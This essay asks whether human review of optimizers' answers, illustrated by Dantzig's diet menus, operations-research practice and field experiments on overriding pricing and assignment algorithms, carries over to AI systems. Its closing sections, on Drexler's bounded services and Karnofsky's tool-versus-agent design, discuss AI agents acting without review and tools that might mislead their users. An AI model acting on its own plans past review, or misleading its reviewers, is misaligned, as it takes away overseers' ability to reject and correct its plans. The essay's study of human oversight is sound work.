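# Whether human review of optimizers' answers carries over from operations research to AI

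## How an optimizer can return an absurd answer

Operations research uses mathematical models to plan and run operations such as production, transport and scheduling. An analyst specifies what a good plan should achieve and what conditions it must meet, and an algorithm called the optimizer searches for the best plan. Analysts usually review the result before anyone acts on it, and practitioners credit this review with stopping plans that were mathematically correct but absurd in practice. Much of modern AI also comes out of optimization. Whether human review protects people there too depends on how optimizers go wrong and what a person can see when they do.

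### The parts of an optimization problem

The field's best-known method dates from 1947, when the mathematician George Dantzig was trying to mechanize planning for the US Air Force. It solves linear programs. *George B. Dantzig* (Cottle, 2024) describes a linear program as the search for activity levels that satisfy a finite list of conditions and make one chosen quantity as large or as small as possible. The conditions are called constraints, and the chosen quantity is called the objective. The answers that satisfy every constraint make up the solution space, and the optimum is the answer in that space with the best objective value. "Linear" means that each activity counts in proportion to its amount, so the tenth kilogram of something adds as much as the first.

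A small case from the textbook chapter *Optimized Diet* has all these parts. A restaurant must add vegetables to its dishes to satisfy inspectors, and the owner wants to spend as little as possible. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the kilograms of carrot, white cabbage and pickled cucumber in each dish. The owner's problem is to minimize the price in euros,

0.75x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.15x₃

subject to

- 35x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ ≥ 0.5 (vitamin A, mg)
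- 60x₁ + 300x₂ + 10x₃ ≥ 15 (vitamin C, mg)
- 30x₁ + 20x₂ + 10x₃ ≥ 4 (fibre, g)
- x₁, x₂, x₃ ≥ 0

Even the obvious last line has to be written, because without it the cheapest answer might contain a negative amount of carrot and count the difference as money saved. With it, the optimum costs 7 cents a dish and consists of 9.5 grams of carrot, 38 grams of cabbage and 290 grams of pickled cucumber. That mixture meets all three nutritional requirements with almost nothing to spare, but few diners would finish it. The cucumbers were cheap because they came from an unsaleable stock in the cellar, and no line of the problem limited how much cucumber a dish could contain. That limit is a missing constraint, a condition people care about that the stated problem leaves out.

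A patient person could get close to the answer by trial and error with three vegetables, but not in planning problems of realistic size. Dantzig (1981), in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, gives the example of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs. Every man gets a job and every job gets a man, which can be done in 70! ways, more than 10¹⁰⁰. If computers had filled the whole Earth and each had examined a billion assignments a second since the big bang, they would still not have finished (Dantzig, *Linear Programming*). The simplex method, Dantzig's procedure for linear programs, avoids checking every possibility. Geometrically, the possible solutions form a many-sided solid, and the method moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. Several constraints are at their limits at a corner, which is one reason optimal plans tend to look extreme.

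A person who receives such a plan cannot compare it with the alternatives one by one, but can judge whether it makes sense.

Before 1947 that judgment entered earlier, through ground rules that senior officers issued to Air Force planners, who had no explicit objective. In an interview with Lustig, in *George Dantzig*, Dantzig said that a big program might contain hundreds of these rules, and gave as a typical one "Go ask General Arnold which alternative he prefers." Dantzig replaced the rules with a single objective, which made it possible to compute a best plan. But the procedure no longer included what the generals knew and had never written down, unless an analyst thought to turn it into a constraint.

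### Dantzig's diet

The first large test of the simplex method was a diet problem. In 1945 the economist George Stigler had looked for the cheapest way to meet nine nutritional requirements for a year, choosing from 77 foods. In the autumn of 1947 nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 man-days applying the new method to his data. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, they arrived at $39.69 a year, only 24 cents below Stigler's estimate. Stigler wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone." He knew they left out taste, variety and the prestige of certain foods. Professional dieticians' cheap menus cost two or three times as much because they allowed for these.

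A few years later Dantzig set out to compute a diet for himself. He had joined the RAND Corporation, a research organization in California, in 1952, and his doctor had told him to lose weight. He told the story in a 1990 essay, *The Diet Problem*, which Conversable Economist quotes at length. Dantzig reasoned that dieters are always hungry, so the program should maximize the feeling of being full instead of minimizing cost. No table listed fullness, so he used the weight of a food minus the weight of its water as a substitute. For xⱼ units of food j, each weighing wⱼ, of which hⱼ was water, the program maximized the sum of (wⱼ − hⱼ)xⱼ over all foods. The menu also had to meet the nutritional requirements and stay under 1,500 calories a day. The program ran on RAND's IBM 701, an early computer, with data on more than 500 foods, and Dantzig asked his wife, Anne, to cook whatever menu it produced.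 His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought this was crazy because analysts solve models for other people to follow.

On the first evening Dantzig read the amounts to Anne over the telephone. She found them a little odd but possible until he reached the last item, 500 gallons of vinegar. She laughed, and Dantzig went looking for a mistake and found it in the data. His source listed vinegar as a weak acid with a water content of zero. Vinegar is almost all water, but in the model every ounce of it counted as filling. Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food and removed it from the list instead of correcting the figure.

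The next day's menu also seemed plausible, except for 200 bouillon cubes. To find out how many he could manage, Dantzig tried four in a cup of hot water at breakfast and spat it out as "pure brine". He called his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt. The doctor said they didn't need one because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. The fault this time was a missing constraint, so Dantzig added a limit of three cubes a day. By his account, that was the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming. Such bounds are now routine. NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem*, an online introduction, lists maximum servings among the constraints an analyst may add to get a better menu.

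The doctor's reply explains well why constraints go missing. People leave out a condition when everyone they deal with already obeys it. The limit on salt existed only in people's good sense, and the 701 had no equivalent.

On the third day, the menu included two pounds of bran. Anne said she doubted Dantzig would make it to the hospital if he ate that much, and offered him at most a couple of cupfuls, finely milled. Dantzig added a limit on bran to the model. The fourth menu was almost the same as the third, except that two pounds of blackstrap molasses replaced the bran, apparently because the two had similar nutritional contents. Anne, who had been studying the menus and thought some of their ideas were good, lost patience and announced that she would put him on her own diet, on which he lost 22 pounds.

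The details vary between accounts. In the interview with Lustig, Dantzig spoke of "a couple of gallons" of vinegar, five bouillon cubes in the cup and a limit of two, and he connected Anne's remark about the hospital with the bouillon. His friend Andrew Vazsonyi wrote a version that did not match Dantzig's memory. *Optimized Diet* gives the amount of vinegar as several litres and calls the truth of the story "not entirely out of the question". In all three accounts, the model first returns the vinegar and then, after Dantzig changes it, about 200 bouillon cubes. An essay written nearly forty years after the event is weak evidence for the quantities. The mechanism can be confirmed without relying on anyone's memory, because it also produces the restaurant's 290 grams of cucumber, and anyone can check that arithmetic.

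### What a reader of the menu could see

Rejecting these menus took no mathematics. The output was a short list of familiar foods in familiar units, so Anne, who had not built the model, could judge it as well as Dantzig could. The size of the errors also made them easier to notice. A wrong zero among more than 500 water figures would be hard to find by proofreading punched cards, but maximization made it conspicuous by listing the affected food in an amount no kitchen could hold.

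Smaller errors would have been harder to catch. If the second menu had asked for eight bouillon cubes, the salt limit would still have been missing, but the menu might have passed for a recipe until somebody tasted the broth. Conversable Economist warns that results can be "deeply flawed in non-obvious ways" even when they are less vivid than Dantzig's. If a railway planner requires at least five minutes for every change of trains, an optimal timetable will probably allow exactly five at many stations, which looks efficient but leads to missed connections as soon as a train is late. Reviewers also can't notice the omission of a condition that nobody knows about. Stigler noted in 1945 that the body needs about thirteen minerals and perhaps half as many vitamins, along with nutrients that nobody had yet discovered, so no reader could have seen that a menu lacked one of those.

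Each repair dealt with a single food and left the objective unchanged, so the next run loaded the menu with whatever scored best among the remaining foods. The limit on bouillon cubes did not limit salt in general, and the limit on bran led to the menu with molasses. Anne and Dantzig caught every absurd menu before it did any harm, but after four rounds they still had no diet that either of them would accept. Anne eventually came up with a diet that worked, using the computer's menus as suggestions. A few more limits might have produced a decent menu, but Dantzig could not tell from the earlier rounds how many more he would need.

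Review here means a person's inspection of the model, the answer or a trial of the answer before the answer is used. The bouillon episode included all three. Anne reviewed the answer when she heard the number 200 and joked about it. Dantzig reviewed the model, meaning the objective, the constraints and the data, when he asked the doctor about salt. The cup at breakfast was a trial, or pilot run, which tests a small part of the plan before anyone carries out the rest.

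These inspections reveal different faults. Reviewing a model means checking whether the stated problem matches the real one. When Dantzig first presented linear programming to a large audience, in 1948, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that the world is nonlinear. Dantzig recalled that the mathematician John von Neumann answered for him, saying that people should use the method if their application satisfies the axioms and otherwise leave it alone. That reply is fair, but it leaves all the checking to the user. Dantzig's own measure of fullness would probably have failed this check, since a second pound of bran does not have the same effect as the first. A trial can supply facts that reading the model cannot. Dantzig could see on paper that 200 cubes were too many, but he had to taste the broth to learn that four were too many, which was safe only because a mouthful of brine does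 little damage.

### What counts as output in AI

With AI, "the optimizer's output" can mean either a trained model or the answers that model produces. Training a machine-learning system is itself an optimization. The solution space consists of all possible settings of the numbers inside a network, the objective is a score on training examples or tasks, and the result is a trained model, which is the network with its learned numbers. The model then produces answers, such as a translation or a delivery route. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) distinguishes these stages. Trained systems typically do not contain the learning algorithms that trained them, and building a system can take far more computation than running it.

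"Model" means different things in the two fields. For Dantzig, the model was the statement of the problem; it went into the optimizer, and a menu came out. In machine learning, the model is what comes out, and it is a mass of numbers that nobody can read as Anne read the menu. Someone who reads a translation and finds it sensible has reviewed one answer, but the trained model will go on to produce others that nobody has seen. Developers can still inspect the training objective and the data, and they can try the trained model on test cases before release, which Drexler regards as a major advantage of building stable systems for specific purposes. Trying the model on test cases is closer to trying the cup of bouillon than to reading the menu.

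Drexler also describes bounded AI services, which do defined tasks and "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". The standard example is translation, where the system receives a text, returns a translation, and is then finished. Drexler argues that developing the translator can also be a bounded task, because designing a system for a given job, on given machines and within a short time, requires no open-ended activity in the world. Most warnings about powerful optimization instead concern systems that pursue open-ended objectives under weak limits on resources.

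Dantzig's diet program wasn't AI, but it would otherwise count as a bounded service because it worked from a fixed list of foods, printed a menu and stopped. Those bounds didn't prevent an absurd answer, but they meant that nobody got 500 gallons of vinegar unless someone chose to buy it, and Anne had all evening to see that the menu was absurd. Drexler's case that advanced AI can be safe relies in part on services that likewise let people review an answer before deciding whether to act on it.

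An AI system may lack the features that made the vinegar easy to reject. People may be unable to follow how the trained model reaches its answers, the system may choose from far more possible answers than there are combinations of 500 foods, and the organization that deploys it may act on the answers faster than anyone can read them. Does human review still protect people under those conditions, and if so, does it do so only for bounded services?

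## How operations researchers reviewed solutions, and what they missed

Anne Dantzig reviewed the menus informally, and only once they arrived. Professional analysts start their review earlier. In *Optimization Tradecraft*, Brown and Rosenthal (2008) describe the habits they learned over several decades and hundreds of projects for military and commercial clients. Both taught at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, and they wrote the advice down because they knew of no teaching material that covered it.

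### Describing and bounding the model

Much of the advice is about work done before there is any answer to review. Brown and Rosenthal often encountered undocumented models, already in use, that gave strange results or could hardly be solved at all. They therefore ask analysts to write a summary without mathematics, in under five pages. It states what the problem is, why it matters, how people would solve it without the analyst, what the analyst is doing about it, and how anyone will know that the work has succeeded. Someone who is not an analyst then reads the summary aloud and explains it back to the analyst, who revises it and repeats the process.

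A separate description explains the mathematics in the client's language. For a limit on raw material, the analyst should write that total production must not use more raw material than will be available in any year, rather than that a sum over item subscripts must be no more than m. The analyst must also state any simplifications, such as that the plan works in whole months.

Clients know the operation but usually can't read the algebra, so a plain description of the model gives them a chance to notice a missing constraint before the optimizer runs. A production manager who reads the sentence about raw material, for example, may remember that another plant has a claim on half the stock. This still depends on the right person reading the description and thinking of the exception.

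Every decision then gets an upper and a lower limit. Dantzig added upper bounds after his model's answer included 200 bouillon cubes, but Brown and Rosenthal recommend setting them before the first run. Good software calculates bounds itself, but it cannot recognize a bogus figure or a feature that the model lacks. A person often can, with a quick calculation. In Brown and Rosenthal's example, the reviewer takes all the steel the world produced in a year and calculates how many cars the model would make from it. If the answer is 2.1 cars, or 10 trillion, then either the figure for steel per car is wrong or the limit on steel has no effect. The same calculation would probably have exposed the problem with the vinegar, since it only requires working out how much of each food the model would allow if the menu contained nothing else.

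Bounds also help keep solutions within the range where the assumption of linearity is roughly true. A cost that curves over a wide range is nearly straight over a narrow one, so a linear model can be accurate close to current operations and badly wrong far from them.

Careful analysts followed this advice, but clients could not count on their analysts doing so. In the 1980s, operational research projects commonly went ahead with little validation of their models.

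### Rerunning the model and reporting the plan

Once the model runs, the analyst changes the inputs and solves it again, many times. Textbooks teach a shortcut called sensitivity analysis, which uses a single solution to calculate how the optimum would respond to a change in one number. Brown and Rosenthal called the classical version "bunk", because in real projects the inputs all change together. They preferred to solve the model again for each what-if question, which better software had made practical. They estimated that the software had become at least 10,000 times faster in fifteen years, not counting gains from faster computers.

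Rerunning a model can also cause problems because optimization, they write, is known for "amplifying small changes in inputs into breathtaking changes in advice." Very different plans may be almost equally good, so a trivial correction to the data can switch the result from one to another. Planners soon stop trusting a model that overturns their schedule for no reason they can recognize. The analyst can prevent this by feeding the published plan back in as an input and limiting departures from it. For example, the limits might allow the use of a resource to change by no more than 2 percent, or allow no more than three yes-or-no choices to change.

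These limits also make review easier, because a planner can carefully check three changes to a familiar plan, but not an entirely new plan every month. However, they make any mistake already in the old plan harder to correct.

Reports should look like the ones planners already use. If planners work from a Gantt chart, which shows each job as a bar along a time line, the model should produce one. When a plan could change a company's profits, Brown and Rosenthal also prepare a cash flow report, an income statement and a balance sheet, and they sometimes spend as long on the reporting as on the model. They recommend putting the managers of marketing, finance and manufacturing in one room with the same statements. Each can then see how the plan affects the other departments, and the factory manager may spot an error that an accountant would miss. Anne needed no special report, because a menu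 is already in a format cooks use.

Managers can also say which limits are real. A manager can often get around a limit by calling a supplier or a superior, and Brown and Rosenthal write that "a phone call beats a clever planning method every time." They therefore advise setting a penalty for breaking each constraint.

### Asking why a plan is optimal

A plan could pass all these checks without anyone understanding it. In *The Purpose of Mathematical Programming Is Insight, Not Numbers*, Geoffrion (1976) complained that an optimizer delivers a solution without explaining why it is the solution, and that columns of figures give users a false sense of security. His remedy was a second model, simple enough to solve with a formula or a little arithmetic. The analyst uses the simple model to predict how the large one will respond to changes in the data, then runs the large one to check the predictions.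 If they hold, the reasoning behind the simple model probably explains the large one too.

Geoffrion tried this on a study for a manufacturer of consumer products. The company had one plant in California, about 130 customer zones across the United States and about 65 possible sites for warehouses. The full model had more than 1,400 yes-or-no variables, and its optimal plan used 24 warehouses. To find out why, Geoffrion began with a model that ignores the map. Demand is uniform, at ρ hundredweight per square mile over an area of A square miles. Each warehouse has a fixed cost of f dollars, and delivery to customers costs t dollars per hundredweight per mile. With n warehouses, the costs that depend on n are

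nf + 0.377ρtA^(3/2) / √n

The first term is the fixed cost, which rises with every warehouse added. The second is the cost of delivery, which falls because more warehouses means shorter trips. The total is lowest when

n* = (A / 3.05) × (ρt / f)^(2/3)

A manager can follow the reasoning without the calculus. Making service areas too small wastes money on buildings, making them too large wastes it on trucks, and the best size balances the two costs. The formula also gives exact predictions. If demand rises by 5 percent, the number of warehouses should rise by 3.3 percent. Geoffrion compared such predictions with the full model.

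| Change in the data | Warehouses before | Warehouses after | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand up 5% | 24 | 24 | 24.8 |
| Delivery rate up 7% | 24 | 25 | 25.1 |
| Delivery rate up 13% | 26 | 28 | 28.2 |
| Fixed cost down 5% | 24 | 25 | 24.9 |

The formula was much worse at predicting the number itself. From the company's average costs it gave about 41 warehouses.

A second simple model, which added the cost of freight from the plant to the warehouses, gave 26 warehouses and implied that this inbound freight should hardly affect the number. But when Geoffrion halved every inbound rate in the full model, the number rose from 24 to 28. Halving every rate also halves the differences between sites. When he instead subtracted the same amount from each rate, which leaves those differences unchanged, the number rose by only one. The number of warehouses therefore depended little on the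 average cost of inbound freight and a good deal on how that cost differed between sites. A third simple model, which let costs differ between warehouses, predicted that the original halving would add 4.4 warehouses, close to the actual increase of four.

This shows a reviewer which figures in the data need the most care, and nobody could have learned it by reading a list of 24 cities.

Agreement between the two models is still limited evidence, because both describe the same stated problem. If both omit an important condition, they can agree and still be wrong.

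### Trying the plan out

A pilot run can expose a condition that every model left out, as Dantzig's cup of bouillon did. In a parallel run, people keep using the existing method alongside the new one and compare the results. Where a real trial would be too costly, analysts sometimes use a simulated one, though a simulation contains only the rules that somebody thought to include. *Simulation as an implementation/support platform for O.R* (2012), an article from the operations research society INFORMS, describes how Eastman Chemical used this approach. Analysts fed the optimizer's results into a simulation that included practical uncertainties, risks and working rules. The future users looked at how the plan performed, and the analysts turned their objections into new constraints. They repeated this until everyone had enough confidence in the result.

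*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment that compared an optimizer with human managers at OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency. OEFA has to close any case that it does not finish within nine months of bringing charges, or twelve with an extension, and by 2023 it had a large backlog. Managers had always chosen which legal analyst got which case, and the agency built the optimizer to do this instead. In the experiment, some analysts, picked at random, worked from the optimizer's lists, while the others still received cases from their managers.

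The optimizer maximized the number of cases completed within each analyst's capacity, given the complexity of the cases and the days each legal stage should take. The agency generated a hundred candidate allocations and chose the one with the highest projected productivity. The result looked better on paper than what the managers had been doing because it spread the work more evenly.

The optimizer's assignments did worse in use. Between August and December 2023, analysts with cases from their managers finished about 40 percent of them on time. The rate was about 5 percentage points lower for analysts with the optimizer's lists. Fines and appeals did not differ, so the managers' advantage did not seem to come from hurried legal work. Ferreira and Cermeño León attributed it to knowledge missing from the agency's records. Managers knew who wrote well, who understood a given industry and who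 was reliable under pressure, and they gave the complex cases to experienced people. The optimizer had none of this information, and the agency had not yet hired 34 of the analysts when it ran the optimizer in June.

These lists contained no error as obvious as 500 gallons of vinegar. A list that gives a difficult mining case to a newcomer looks much like any other unless the reader knows both the case and the newcomer. A team leader might well have noticed, but team leaders had no say over the optimizer's lists in the experiment, so it cannot show whether their review would have recovered the lost 5 points. Detecting a plausible error can take a lot of effort. The agency needed five months, some 1,400 cases and a randomly chosen comparison group to detect this one.

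### When managers refuse

Even a plan that passes its trials needs a manager to adopt it. *A Survey of Management Science Implementation Problems*, published in 1979, cites an estimate that only about 40 percent of projects in management science, the usual name for operations research in business, were ever fully implemented. The other 60 percent could be seen as the result of a final review, in which practical people rejected plans that would not work in practice.

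Some of those refusals were surely wise, but managers turn down good plans as well as bad ones, and the 60 percent also includes projects they adopted in part. According to INFORMS, many successful studies go unused because analysts fail to explain the details and benefits to the people who would have to act on them. Brown and Rosenthal mention clients who feared that a successful project would threaten their jobs, and organizations that rejected a good solver because its licensing system was a nuisance. They once competed against a firm that offered no estimate of how far its plans fell short of the best possible. Brown and Rosenthal did offer one, and the rival tried to turn the client against them for this honesty, writing that "these guys admit their solutions may not be right."

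Refusals are evidence of good judgement only if reviewers are more likely to reject bad plans than good ones. An implementation rate cannot show whether they are, because nobody finds out how a rejected plan would have turned out.

### Plans that look sound to every reader

Some plans have faults that even a careful and willing reader would miss. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) examined 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection that researchers use to test optimization software. They wanted to know how very small errors in the data affect an optimal plan.

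Ben-Tal and Nemirovski report the figures in a later survey, *Robust optimization* (2002). They left unchanged any coefficient that looked exact, such as a 1 or a simple fraction, and everything in the equality constraints. They treated the remaining coefficients as measurements and changed them at random by up to 0.01 percent, while keeping the plan the same. In 13 of the 90 programs, the plan then violated at least one constraint by more than 50 percent of its right-hand-side value.

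One program, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Constraint 372 requires a weighted sum of 28 activities to be at least 23.387405. The weights are figures like 8.598819, with more digits than anyone is likely to know about a real industrial process. The optimal plan satisfies the constraint, but if the uncertain weights shift by 0.01 percent in the worst combination, the sum falls short by about 105, or 450 percent of the required amount.

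Such small changes can do this because the terms in the sum are very large. Changing a weight by 0.01 percent changes its term by 0.01 percent, so for the changes to add up to 105, the terms must add up to about a million, ignoring their signs. The plan meets the constraint because the positive and negative terms almost cancel, leaving 23. If a shop took in half a million dollars and spent 23 dollars less, a tiny error in either figure could likewise turn its profit into a loss.

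A person reading this plan would see a thousand activity levels, all of which might look normal. Constraint 372 would hold if the reader checked it by hand. The fault appears only when someone keeps the plan fixed and changes the data.

Even repeated runs can miss a plan's sensitivity to small measurement errors. When an analyst changes a weight and solves the model again, the optimizer returns a new plan that satisfies the new constraint, so every run looks fine. Brown and Rosenthal separately advise looking for a single plan that performs acceptably across a set of scenarios. This is closer to the right test, provided the scenarios include small measurement errors as well as wars and recessions.

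Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found the same weakness in an antenna design that looks excellent on a graph. The antenna has 40 rings, and the optimizer chooses a weight for each so that the antenna is sensitive in one range of directions and almost insensitive in the others. The target response in the wanted range was between 0.9 and 1, and the optimal design kept the response in the unwanted range down to 0.018. But the weights correspond to physical devices, which nobody can build exactly. With random errors of up to 0.1 percent in the weights, the response in the unwanted range was between 97 and 536 in a hundred simulated antennas.

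Analysts can fix this by requiring the plan to satisfy its constraints for every value of the data within a stated range. An antenna designed this way had an unwanted response of about 0.065 with or without the 0.1 percent errors. In the NETLIB programs, protecting against errors of that size never worsened the objective by more than 1 percent. But an analyst has to think of the requirement beforehand, and can't tell from reading the finished plan that it is needed.

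About one program in seven had an optimal plan that could fail badly for reasons no reader would see. This doesn't mean that 13 organizations acted on bad plans. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had to guess which coefficients were uncertain, and violating a constraint in the model may lead to nothing worse than overtime in the factory.

### When staff overrule the algorithm

At the other extreme, some errors are so obvious that anyone who looked would catch them. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe two cases in which nobody was supervising the pricing algorithms. In one, the price of a textbook rose to $23 million. In the other, thousands of products went on sale for £0.01, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000 each. Most decisions that reviewers see are far more ordinary, and several companies have run experiments to find out whether staff improve on the algorithm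 in those cases.

The most detailed evidence comes from Zalando, a European online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets the discount on each product in each country. Category managers, whose category may be as narrow as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it with a lower price. In the period studied, their overrides covered about 7 percent of daily prices and 15 percent of revenue. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments that blocked a random share of these overrides and compared the results.

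The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. To limit the commercial risk, the researchers included only overrides that ranked in the worse half by the company's profit forecasts. The category managers did not know about the experiment. Blocking their overrides raised prices by about 30 percent and cut sales by 65 percent, but profit on the affected products rose by 237 percent. If Zalando had run only this experiment, it might reasonably have abolished overrides.

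The second experiment covered the whole range, about 650,000 products in eight countries, and blocked overrides regardless of their predicted quality. This time, blocking them had no significant effect on profit overall. Blocking the overrides in the better half of the ranking did reduce profit, but the managers' good and bad decisions roughly offset each other.

Huelden and colleagues had designed the first experiment as a pilot. The precaution taken to keep it safe made it unrepresentative, so its result did not carry over to the full range. Many pilots carry this risk, since organizations prefer to try a new method where mistakes will do the least harm.

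The managers had knowledge to contribute, because fashion trends move quickly and are hard to turn into data. But they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could adjust to each market. Pricing managers then had to approve the overrides before they took effect. They reviewed them in batches that could contain thousands of products, and checked only whether the overall level of discounts suited the country. Two groups of people at Zalando thus reviewed the algorithm's prices, but neither checked each new price against conditions in each country.

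Results elsewhere are similarly mixed. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) reports that merchants' overrides reduced overall profit at a retailer of car spare parts. The merchants did better than the decision tool on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that newer products have short sales histories, so the tool has less data and the merchants' knowledge is more useful.

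Store managers may also resist advice about when to order. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that they kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushing to place orders it did not. The most encouraging result, summarized in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022), is that analysts at a hotline for reports of child maltreatment were more likely to override an AI recommendation when it was mistaken. Reviewers need this ability to recognize mistakes, and a reviewer who overrides often may not have it.

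Overrides can be informative even when they slow the work. In the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, an algorithm specifies which items go into which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, observed that workers departed from the instructions for 5.8 percent of packages. Sometimes the worker had found a better solution. In other cases the instructions were too intricate to follow exactly, and the worker might use a bigger box instead. On the whole, the departures slowed packing. Sun and colleagues then built an algorithm that predicts when a worker is likely to switch to a larger box and adjusts the instructions in advance. In a randomized trial against the old algorithm, it reduced switching from 29.5 to 23.8 percent of the packages it targeted and cut their average packing time by 4.5 percent.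 The workers' departures had revealed that the original algorithm lacked a constraint requiring packing plans to be ones a person could carry out.

These experiments measure average results over ordinary days. A company might sensibly keep reviewers who lose a little money most weeks if they would also stop a £0.01 price before it went live. None of the experiments lasted long enough, or included enough disasters, to measure the value of preventing them.

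### Stanford's vaccine list

Reviewers may also fail when the rule is readable, the result is plainly wrong and somebody has noticed. In December 2020 Stanford Medicine received its first Covid-19 vaccines and used a formula to decide which staff would get them first. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, explain that the formula was a list of rules written by people, with no machine learning. It ranked staff by factors such as age and job. Karen Hao, a reporter who covered the story, told Marketplace that the formula was not very complex and that researchers had argued over whether it counted as an algorithm.

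Stanford had more than 1,300 residents, the doctors in training who do much of a hospital's front-line work. Michigan Public's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020) reported that only seven of them were among the first 5,000 people selected for the vaccine. The formula gave points for where a person worked. Residents had no assigned location, so they got zero points for it, according to an email described by Palo Alto Online (2020), and they got few points for age because they were young. Senior faculty who had worked from home since March made the list.

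Every rule in the formula has a sensible purpose. Older people are more likely to die of Covid-19, and some hospital units are more dangerous than others. But the formula didn't measure who was treating Covid patients that month. Ross and Brodwin give the example of a 68-year-old chief clinician who normally works on the wards but is now seeing patients by video. Age and job title would place the clinician near the front of the line, even though they have almost no chance of catching the virus at work.

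A reader could study the rules and miss this, because the problem shows only when someone works out a typical resident's score. A reader of the list of names would also have to count the residents to notice it. A small trial would have exposed it at once. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist and AI researcher at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have emailed the tool to staff and asked them to enter their age, job and level of training.

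But Stanford may have found the error without a trial. In a letter to the hospital's leaders on Thursday night, the chief residents wrote that, as they understood it, someone had identified the error on Tuesday and the leaders had decided not to revise the list before releasing it on Thursday. A neurology resident wrote to NPR, whose report Michigan Public carried, that people had reviewed the results several times. In their apology, the leaders did not confirm those details but conceded that they "should have acted more swiftly to address the errors." The first injections went ahead on Friday, and more than 200 residents and fellows protested the same day. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) reports that the hospital then adopted a new method that gave more weight to exposure to the virus.

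The wrong people reviewed Stanford's list. Hao told Marketplace that no residents took part in the decision, so the people with the most to lose could only object after others had approved it. Dantzig and Anne had every reason to check the computer's diet closely, and the power to refuse it, because he would have to eat it and she would have to cook it.

### Why the stories favour review

People trust human review in large part because of stories like the one about the vinegar. When someone catches an absurd plan, the analyst has a good anecdote and no damage to explain. But if a plan is merely wrong, a company may spend 4 percent too much on freight for ten years without anyone discovering the error.

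The success rate of review is the number of bad plans reviewers caught divided by the number of all bad plans, including those they missed. Anecdotes cover only some of the plans they caught. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred plans are faulty, ten of them ludicrous and ninety plausible. Reviewers catch all ten ludicrous plans and nine of the plausible ones. They have stopped 19 percent of the bad plans, but nearly every story that people retell will be about the ludicrous ones.

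Published case studies have a similar bias. Brown and Rosenthal observe that few analysts admit to their failures and false starts. They single out presentations for the Edelman award, a prize for applied operations research, which include very impressive results but rarely discuss what went wrong. They acknowledge that their own view may be distorted in the opposite direction, because colleagues and former students call them when a model goes wrong.

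The experiments in Peru and at Zalando avoid both biases because the researchers counted every decision, including those too ordinary to become anecdotes. The anecdotes from Dantzig's day have no such count, so they can show that reviewers sometimes caught absurd plans, but not that reviewers usually caught bad ones.

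## The view that human review carries over to bounded AI services

Some writers on AI still want a machine to compute the plan and a person to decide whether to use it, as in Dantzig's kitchen. They base their case on how developers could build AI systems and how those systems could help the reviewer, not on how well operations researchers caught errors in the past.

### A tool that displays its plan

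Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) explains why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-directed, did not recommend donating to that institute. The institute studied the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It expected such a computer to act in the world to achieve a built-in objective. Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, and gave Google Maps as an example. The program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another.

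Karnofsky called this kind of program a tool, as opposed to an agent. Both use the data they have to calculate which action would do best on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the user the action, its probable results and other actions that scored well.

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had debated the idea by email the year before. Jaan Tallinn was a programmer who supported the institute, and Karnofsky sketched for him, in a few lines of code, how a general intelligence could work like Google Maps:

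1. Turn the user's request into a scoring function U.
2. Take an action a from a fixed list, and predict its outcome f(a, D) from a fixed set of data D.
3. Calculate the score U(f(a, D)), and keep the action if it beats the best so far.
4. After the last action on the list, report the one with the highest score.

No computer could try every action in turn in a realistic problem, as Dantzig's example of 70 men and 70 jobs shows, so a real system would need a cleverer search. Its last step would still be "report", and a programmer would turn it into an agent by replacing that step with "execute".

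The report would contain more than Anne Dantzig got. Karnofsky imagined a display that breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different dates and assumptions. Such a display would partly address Geoffrion's complaint that an optimizer delivers a solution without explaining it.

According to Karnofsky, a tool has no objective that a misleading display would serve. It may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect trickery. He also wanted people to be able to correct their mistakes. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if the institute released an agent, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had first checked the argument that its objective was safe. His reason was that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops." With a tool, people can reject a plan, add a constraint and run the program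 again, as Dantzig did after each menu.

Karnofsky said that a system lacking data it needs could recommend what to collect and explain why. Developers might later drop particular steps of human review, once experience had shown that the system handled them well. That is reasonable for small matters, but review could disappear this way. If a reviewer reports no problems for months, the record doesn't show whether the system is reliable or the reviewer has stopped looking.

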